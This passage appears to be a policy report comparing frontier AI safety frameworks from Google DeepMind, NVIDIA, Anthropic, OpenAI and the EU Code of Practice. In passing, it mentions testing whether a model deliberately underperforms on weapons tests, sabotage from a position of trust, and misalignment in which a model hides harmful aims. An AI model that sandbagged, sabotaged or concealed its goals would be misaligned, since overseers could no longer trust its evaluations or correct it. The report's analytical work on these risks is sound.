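Google DeepMind makes a similar allowance for security. For models that reach any of its misuse CCLs, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is the second level on a scale by the research organization RAND, plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state attackers. But weaker security can be adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. For AI that could fully automate the work of any of its research teams,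 Google DeepMind recommends Level 4 but emphasizes that the whole field must adopt it.

At the machine learning R&D levels, the considerations for deployment safeguards do not include the comparison with rivals. The framework does not explain the omission, but a rival's model does little to reduce the danger of a company losing control of its own model.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two stages in the autumn of 2026. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on October 1 that the model was going first to a select group of trusted cybersecurity defenders, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access on October 13. The breadth of a release matters because more people could misuse the model after general access, even if its abilities were the same in both stages. Version 3.1 allows Google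 to skip the full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers, provided the governance function accepts the risk.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the framework to misuse and loss of control. Eleven months earlier, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had included misalignment only as an exploratory addition to the four risk domains. For Argon, Google considered whether the model might recognize weapons tests and deliberately underperform on them. Outside testers examined the model in all three areas of misuse.

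Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It found that some parts of the research process are becoming automated, but humans remain involved. Version 3.1 has two machine learning R&D levels. A model reaches the "acceleration" level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the "automation" level when it can fully replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. Based on these findings, Argon is below both levels.

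For this judgment, version 3.1 allows Google to use evidence about its own rate of progress as well as tests. Google reasons that nobody else is likely to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does. That is sensible, and progress inside the company is better evidence than a benchmark, but outsiders cannot easily check it. The threshold has also become vaguer. The first version of the framework suggested a tripling in the pace of algorithmic progress, whereas version 3.1 uses only the word "substantially". Because the new level is reached only after the acceleration has happened, any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold.

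### NVIDIA's categories and scores

NVIDIA's method assigns a number to almost everything. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) describes a general system for the company's AI products, from shop cameras to self-driving cars, and explains how it would apply to frontier models, which NVIDIA was not developing at the time.

Assessors first place a product in one of five model risk (MR) categories. They rate its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the category.

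| Category | Example of use | Example of capabilities | Autonomy | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail | Object detection | User queries the model directly | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Education | Text generation | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare | Molecule discovery | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document results and safeguards, with periodic review |
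| MR4 | Defense | Biometric identification | Autonomous agent with human oversight | A business unit leader approves a detailed assessment |
| MR5 | None listed | Wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | An independent committee approves a detailed assessment |

The second step, the detailed assessment, scores each hazard separately:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

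Frequency runs from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). The other four inputs are each scored 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers being worse. For example, a permanent harm scores 2 for duration and a passing one scores 0.5. The result can range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

Suppose a retailer uses the model from the invented example to answer billing questions. The model's use and autonomy are both MR1, but its capabilities are broad and undefined, so its overall category is MR5 and an independent committee must approve it. If NVIDIA tested the model on billing questions and technically restricted it to them, the category could drop to MR4, and a business unit leader could approve it instead.

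The ratings below cover two hazards of the unrestricted model. The first is that it helps someone carry out the attack that kills 1,000 people, which would happen an extra 0.4 times a year before safeguards and 0.04 times after. The second is that it gives customers wrong billing information. The ratings are plausible, but NVIDIA does not define "low" or "high" probability, so another assessor could choose differently.

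| Input | Attack, before safeguards | Attack, after safeguards | Billing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Low: 2 | Very low: 1 | High: 4 |
| Duration | Permanent: 2 | Permanent: 2 | Intermittent: 1 |
| Speed of onset | Rapid: 1 | Rapid: 1 | Rapid: 1 |
| Detectability | Hard to detect: 1 | Hard to detect: 1 | Hard to detect: 1 |
| Predictability | Random: 2 | Random: 2 | Uniform: 1 |
| Score | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 | 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 |

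Under NVIDIA's scoring, billing errors rate almost as high as an attack expected to kill 400 people a year, and higher than the same attack once safeguards are in place. The main reason is that NVIDIA measures severity by how long a harm lasts and how fast it arrives, not by how many people it kills.

No particular score triggers any action. The approvals depend on the MR category, which NVIDIA assigns during the design phase, before anyone scores a hazard. Engineers use the scores to compare a hazard before and after they add controls, and to decide on trade-offs between risks. In NVIDIA's own template, the score for disinformation falls from 49 to 5 after engineers block toxic prompts, limit how fast people can use the system and add a hidden watermark. The formula cannot produce 49 (the nearest possible score is 48), so the template seems to be an illustration rather than a real assessment.

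### Why a score of 18 is not a probability

NVIDIA's inputs are ordinal, meaning they rank categories without fixing the distances between them. "Low" probability is worse than "very low", but not necessarily twice as bad. In the table, safeguards cut attacks tenfold, from 0.4 a year to 0.04, but the score only halves. Another tenfold cut would not change the score, because the frequency rating is already at its minimum of 1.

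Multiplying ordinal numbers makes this worse, because the result depends on labels chosen for convenience. If NVIDIA numbered its four frequency levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, their order would be the same. But billing errors would score 20 and the attack before safeguards would still score 18, so the ranking of the two hazards would reverse.

Probabilities have a scale with fixed intervals, and evidence can show that an estimate is wrong. If a developer estimates 0.04 attacks a year for each of 50 similar models, it should expect about 20 attacks in ten years. A hundred attacks would show that the estimate was far too low, but no number of attacks could show that a score of 18 was wrong. A developer can also multiply a probability by a death toll and compare the result with a limit.

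Simkin and colleagues write that people perceive risk differently, so the exact quantity of a risk "does not provide much insight", and that comparing relative levels across models and types of risk is far more valuable. The scores can help an engineer see which feature of a hazard a control would improve. They are less reliable for the comparison NVIDIA values most, since a different but equally reasonable set of labels can change which hazard is rated worse.

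## What replaced Anthropic's fixed capability triggers?

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to hold a model back if the company's safeguards were too weak for the model's capabilities. It now promises to publish a risk assessment and explain why it is going ahead with the model. It has no scoring formula like NVIDIA's.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy stopped applying AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to models and kept them only as labels for safeguards. Separate capability thresholds determined which safeguards applied, so Anthropic could respond to one dangerous ability without reclassifying the whole model.

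The triggers were already becoming less fixed. Anthropic came to think that tests chosen in advance, like its 2023 autonomy test, could miss new dangers or flag a model too early, so version 2.0 required staff to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. Anthropic also turned its self-copying threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and preparation. Anthropic (2026) lists some lapses from the policy's first year on its updates page, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic prompting techniques that can bring out a model's full ability.

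Version 2.1, in March 2025, split the threshold for AI research in two. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 2.2 followed in May, the month Anthropic first released models with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It no longer required those safeguards to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that its weapons scenarios involve many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's refusals than through theft.

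In version 2.2, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels", but it never gave a figure for "acceptable". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out an exception in a footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

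### Claude Opus 4.6

The AI R&D-4 threshold soon became hard to apply. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but conceded that confidently ruling out the threshold was "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with aims of its own and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them.

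Although it was unclear whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic did much of the work that crossing it would have required. At the launch of the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 with the model's announcement. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. Anthropic's approach was a sensible response to an unclear result, although it left the decision about the threshold with the company that would face added requirements if the model crossed it.

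Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4. The only research threshold in version 3.0 is roughly the old AI R&D-5, so a model's ability to do a junior researcher's job no longer triggers anything by itself.

### The parts of version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective February 24, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do, because Anthropic no longer believes one company can keep the overall risk low. The table gives the thresholds from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

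| A model crosses the threshold if it can | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Stand in for one of the few specialists able to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND Level 4 |
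| Plausibly carry out sabotage, from a position of trust, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk in public | A strong argument that AI systems will not do this |
| Replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress | Complete ambitious security projects, log and check all critical AI development, and publish reviewed Risk Reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, the models themselves and insiders up to the chief executive |

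The "strong argument" in the right-hand column replaces the lists of controls that used to define higher ASLs. Anthropic now considers those lists too rigid. It admits that companies may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and would prefer third parties to judge.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. They are not hard commitments, but the company publicly grades itself on them and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. Some goals are fairly easy to check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one was to find at least as many serious ways around its weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic declared this goal met on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, based on a comparison it made itself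 between an automated system and bounties it had run between April and September.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report describes how a model might cause a catastrophe, the evidence about its abilities and behavior, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk, which is a different acceptance criterion from the old one. In the invented example, a company that accepts only risks below some level has to ask whether 40 expected deaths a year is too many. Under version 3.0, it asks whether the model does enough good to make up for them, so a larger benefit can justify a larger risk.

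External review is required only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic.

### What happens after a crossing

If Anthropic concludes that a new model has crossed the automated research threshold, its staff draft an assessment and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.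 Google DeepMind also considers rivals' models, but Anthropic commits to saying publicly when it thinks its own models pose significant risk in absolute terms.

Anthropic must delay the model in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it has made a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it must delay until its safety measures match or exceed theirs.

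This leaves out a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for. It also leaves out cases where the evidence is unclear, which Anthropic expects to happen often. In both cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing, but it has not promised to.

| Commitment before February 2026 | Status in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections for models past the first weapons threshold | Kept, whatever competitors do |
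| No training or release unless safeguards keep risk at an acceptable level | Dropped, apart from the two situations above |
| Security near RAND Level 4 for more capable models | Now a recommendation to the industry |
| Affirmative case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Dropped |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons as risk categories | Dropped |
| Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel for staff to report violations | Kept |
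| Matching a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar | New, but with no promise to delay |

Even the commitments Anthropic kept are voluntary, and the board can change them after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised the policy four times in the five months after version 3.0.

### Revising the thresholds

Most of the difficulty was over what "doubling" meant. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the research threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. On April 2, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

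AI can double the pace of algorithmic progress without doubling the overall rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. To cross the threshold, AI would have to fit two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If AI made researchers productive enough to double only the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise ninefold while computing power still tripled. That 27-fold gain equals one and a half normal years of progress, so the model would not cross the threshold.

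Version 3.4, on July 8, addressed the case where AI tools speed up research while other sources of progress weaken. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, and AI keeps it at ninefold, then AI has doubled the rate. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to identify when progress becomes self-reinforcing. Progress now has to reach double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

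This defines the danger better, but no one can test a model against it, because that requires estimating how fast the whole field would be moving without AI tools.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company believed AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also assessed the pace of research at Anthropic. Its central estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from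 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

METR's estimate of two, with a range of 1.3 to 3, cannot settle whether progress has doubled, and its comparison period does not exactly match Anthropic's baseline. The result therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Under version 2.0, staff had to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, which they could hardly have done with numbers like these. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the research threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has, so uncertainty now favors continuing.

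Anthropic's revision of the threshold for new weapons, in version 3.3 on May 26, was more straightforward. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Now the model must be able to replace a scarce expert. With its help, a well-funded team with recent PhDs from top programs must be able to manage the whole job, from design to release, when with the best AI models of 2023 it would have needed one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The 2023 models are a fixed baseline, like OpenAI's 2021 tools. The required harm is lower than before, since a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19 now qualifies. The required help from the model is greater and easier to picture, although a full test of it is as impossible to run as Karnofsky's ideal experiment.

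The other changes are procedural. Version 3.2, on April 29, let the trust request an external review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.0 had promised completely unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 guarantees them only to a group of at least 200 employees, and most staff now get a lightly redacted version.

### Do Risk Reports quantify risk?

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, it announced "Risk Reports that quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy itself only requires Anthropic to "analyze" the risk left after safeguards for each kind of threat and then assess the overall risk, both of which it could do without giving any probabilities.

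The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, is 186 pages long. Its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings has eight claims, each with a headline in words rather than numbers. For example, models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and expected harm from known misalignment is "low". The argument focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic had Claude, the model family being assessed, review the assessment.

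One of Anthropic's claims is that undetected "severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely". A model with this problem would have harmful aims in almost every context and hide them. Anthropic supports the claim with four kinds of evidence.

- Its experience with earlier models suggests that the problem is "unlikely".
- Its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
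- The training that these particular models went through makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The results of its alignment assessment make it "unlikely".

The combined chance depends on whether the four are independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. Starting from even odds, if the four are completely independent, the combined odds are 1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 1/9 = 1/441, or about 0.2%. If they largely repeat the same information, the chance stays near 10%. Anthropic also considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such a model existed. If that means 60%, the chance that the problem exists and the safeguards fail is about 0.1% in the first case and 4% in the second. Many people would call a 0.1% chance of catastrophe low, but few would say the same of 4%.

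The argument could be used to calculate risk from the chance that something is wrong and the chance that safeguards catch it, which improves on a list of capabilities. But the final ratings are still words. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and readers can't tell from those words whether the risk doubled or grew twentyfold.

### The evidence behind the ratings

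The February report, the first under the new policy, rated the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that section and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported the rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model, and METR criticized its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had found that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's most important objection was that Anthropic considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before then.

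METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. With only the report to go on, it would probably have disagreed with the rating. By August, models did so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability that the scores no longer showed how much better a new model was, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document. Anthropic still rated the research risk low, but less confidently than in February.

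According to the August report, as covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. These filters are part of the ASL-3 protections, the one safeguard that Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its competitors do. Nobody had noticed the failure when Anthropic issued its February ratings, and in August the company revised its assessment of known weapons for the worse.

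The gap shows that a confident rating can depend on a safeguard that is partly switched off. It also shows a benefit of regular reports, because Anthropic must disclose in each one any departure from the practices it had described before. A capability threshold would not have revealed the gap.

Outside reviewers need enough access to find such errors and the freedom to publish them. Under version 3.4, reviewers in a full external review may publish anything except confidential information. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review of that section of the August report or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and the METR reviewers kept their conclusions, but they had worked only from the internal version of the report. They expected different terms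 in future.

METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic did redact most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but outsiders cannot check how it reached them.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI's assessment

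Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. Their main worry was that Anthropic, without a commitment to pause, is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause faces a scandal, but one that publishes a report admitting high risk and then goes ahead probably does not. They also feared that other companies would drop their own commitments without adopting Anthropic's new reports.

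They were less worried than some critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the footnote had always allowed an exception. They thought the company could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the third option, and thought the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

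Their argument is persuasive about the old promise but weaker as a defense of the new policy, because being honest about dropping a limit does not replace it. They partly acknowledge this, noting that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that it could have made more commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. The changes since February have improved outside scrutiny more than they have limited Anthropic's discretion. The trust can now demand a review, and Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators who are meant to have access similar to its employees'.

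On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's steps voluntary and unilateral, and still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic's decision partly answers the worry about pausing, since a company can evidently hold back models without a rule that forces it to. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and its policy states no level of risk at which it must wait.

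Anthropic may add another kind of limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the October version of the Roadmap includes a plan for a framework on how fast AI development should proceed, to go with its rules for individual models. In November, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

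## What does the EU Code of Practice ask providers to accept or reject?

Anthropic can change its own policy at any time, but in the European Union it must also comply with the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act, which has applied since August 2, 2025, requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce the models' "systemic risks". The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. A systemic risk is one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with effects that can spread widely through the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

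The Act gives companies little detail on how to do this. The European Commission appointed independent experts to work out one way, and published their General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments divided into numbered measures. The Commission expects this chapter to concern only a small number of providers.

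Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must comply with Article 55 whether or not they sign. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, although following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. OpenAI has signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and wrote its 2026 framework to fit that chapter.

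The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

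### From a risk to an estimate

Meta and OpenAI chose the dangers that their own frameworks cover. A signatory of the Code can add to the list of risks but cannot shorten it, because four are always on it:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- Loss of control over a model
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

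As a signatory, OpenAI must therefore assess manipulation, nuclear and radiological risks, although its Preparedness Framework no longer tracks any of them. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to critical infrastructure, public mental health or democratic processes.

The provider then works toward an estimate of each risk. In the invented example, 200 people a year attempt a harmful act, and a model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The provider starts with a scenario, such as a small group using the model to plan the act. It gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as incident records and expert interviews, which might supply the 200 attempts and the 0.1%. Its tests of the model supply the 0.3%, and must include open-ended testing to find capabilities nobody thought to look for. In risk modeling, the provider links these pieces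 into a pathway that ends in 1,000 deaths.

Under the next step, Measure 3.4, "Signatories will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk." This goes beyond the criteria of Meta and OpenAI, none of which depends on a probability. But the estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and two of the Code's three examples contain no numbers.

| Form of estimate | Example in the Code | The invented case in that form |
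|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" | "moderate" |
| Qualitative matrix | "probability: unlikely" × "impact: high" | unlikely × high |
| Quantitative matrix | "X-Y%" × "X-Y EUR damage" | 1–10% a year × 500–5,000 deaths |

If the safeguards stopped only half of the added successes instead of 90%, the model would cause an extra 0.2 attacks a year instead of 0.04. The chance of at least one extra attack in a year would rise from about 4% to about 18%, so the provider would have to change the last row. It could leave the other two unchanged, since many people would still call an 18% chance "unlikely".

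A provider can therefore comply with Measure 3.4 without giving any numbers. But its estimation methods must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and governance, beyond accepted best practice. If numerical methods for estimating AI risk reach that forefront, a provider that describes risk only in words may find it harder to argue that it complies.

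### How the provider decides

In Commitment 4, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to "describe and justify" its way of deciding in its Framework, the policy document that each signatory writes and gives to the AI Office. For each of the four listed risks, Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define a scale of "systemic risk tiers" that meet three conditions:

- The tiers are "defined in terms of model capabilities" and "may additionally incorporate" the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable metrics.
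- They "are measurable".
- They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

For any other systemic risk, the provider may use a different kind of criterion if tiers would not suit it.

Under the first condition, a description of what a model can do is enough to define a tier, and a risk estimate can supplement that description but not replace it. The glossary nevertheless defines a tier as corresponding to "a certain level of systemic risk". That is hard to reconcile with the invented cases at the start, where expected deaths ranged from 4 to 4,000 a year for the same capability.

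To close this gap, the provider must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and justify how this "ensures" that each one is. It must do the same for "the overall systemic risk", meaning all the risks together. If risks were measured in expected deaths, a provider could add 40 from one risk to 10 from another, but the Code contains no method for adding a "moderate" to an "unlikely × high".

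The deadlines in effect require a Framework in advance, although Measure 4.1 does not use those words. A provider must complete its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model covered by the rules, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, so the Code is more specific about how to quantify timing than harm.

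### The safety margin

Providers must apply their criteria with a safety margin that allows for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that attackers will get around the safeguards.

Suppose a provider would accept at most 50 expected deaths a year from the invented act. The provider estimates 40, which leaves a margin of 10.

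- If the tests missed some ability and the true success rate is 0.4%, the model adds 60 deaths a year.
- If the safeguards stop 85% of added successes instead of 90%, it also adds 60.
- If both are true, it adds 90.

A fairly small error in either input uses up the margin. The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify its size. It also doesn't define a margin for tiers that are described only in words. For these, a provider can act before a model reaches the tier, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds, or assume that a model has reached the tier unless tests show otherwise.

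### If the risk is unacceptable

Measure 4.2 is much firmer. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the provider can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must fix this before proceeding by withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary, adding safeguards, and repeating the full assessment, starting with risk identification.

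The measure does not excuse a provider because its rivals are less careful. Anthropic, by contrast, promises to delay a model only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. A signatory could try to write a comparison with rival models into its own acceptance criteria, but it would have to justify that to the AI Office. The Code itself makes such a comparison in its security commitment, which exempts a model less capable than one that anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

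The provider sets out its decision in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. In the report, the provider must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margins, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release.

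### How the rules changed during drafting

The experts wrote three drafts before the final text. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on December 19, they wanted tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". They removed this requirement from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on March 11, because it contradicted the freedom they gave each company to define its own tiers. The table compares the third draft with the final text.

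| Subject | March 2025 draft | July 2025 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for tiers | Capabilities, tendencies, harmful outcomes or scenarios, expected harm, numerical risk estimates, or a mixture | Capabilities, with tendencies, risk estimates and other metrics as optional additions |
| Compulsory tier | One at which the risk is unacceptable, particularly without safeguards | One that the model has not reached |
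| Numbers in the risk estimate | Required where possible and appropriate | Optional |
| Link between estimate and criteria | The provider must be able to compare the two | The provider must take the results of its analysis into account |
| Safety margin | "Sufficiently wide", and numerical where possible | "Appropriate", with no preference for numbers |
| Decision | The comparison will "inform" whether to proceed | The provider proceeds only if the risk is acceptable |

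The final text is stricter than the March draft about what follows from an unacceptable risk, but looser about how a provider measures risk. Under the draft, a provider could have defined a tier as a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, without mentioning capabilities. The draft included "our model has an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses" as an example of an estimate. Under the final text, a provider can still produce such an estimate but cannot define a tier by that estimate alone.

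Some commentators had wanted the experts to define tiers by risk instead. ACM Europe TPC, the European policy committee of a computing society, recommended using both likelihood and severity, as is usual in managing operational and cyber risks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) suggested that tiers could classify AI systems by expected harm. It also argued that defining an "unacceptable" level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept.

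The most important change in the table concerns the level of danger a provider must name. The March draft required a level that the provider would treat as unacceptable, while the final text requires one that its model has not reached. The provider may plan to allow that level too, with more safeguards, and then define another above it, so the rule makes companies look ahead without requiring them to name a stopping point.

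The experts had at first wanted companies to forecast when their models would reach each tier. In March they narrowed this to forecasts of dangerous capabilities, because companies and others had told them that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. The same difficulty may explain why capabilities became compulsory in July.

The change may have mattered less in practice than on paper. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for companies based on the March draft, defines its "unacceptable" tiers mostly by capabilities, even though the March draft allowed tiers based on expected harm. A model reaches the weapons tier if it gives guidance that "significantly increases the likelihood of success" for non-experts trying to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. The tier specifies the number of deaths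 but doesn't quantify "significantly." METR also warned that scores on the public tests it lists don't map clearly to a model's capacity for real-world harm. A tier can therefore be measurable with an existing test even if the score reveals little about the harm.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, partly as the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires. In it, OpenAI says it currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The framework covers severe harm, such as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the scale that California's law uses.

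The document contains no probabilities. OpenAI says it estimates systemic risks, "where appropriate and practicable", with tiers that "concretely describe things an AI system might be able to help someone do". The risk estimate is therefore largely a choice among tiers that describe capabilities.

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
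| 1 | Help no better than public resources, or material technical help with known methods | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Reliable work on complex tasks, below expert level; deception only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
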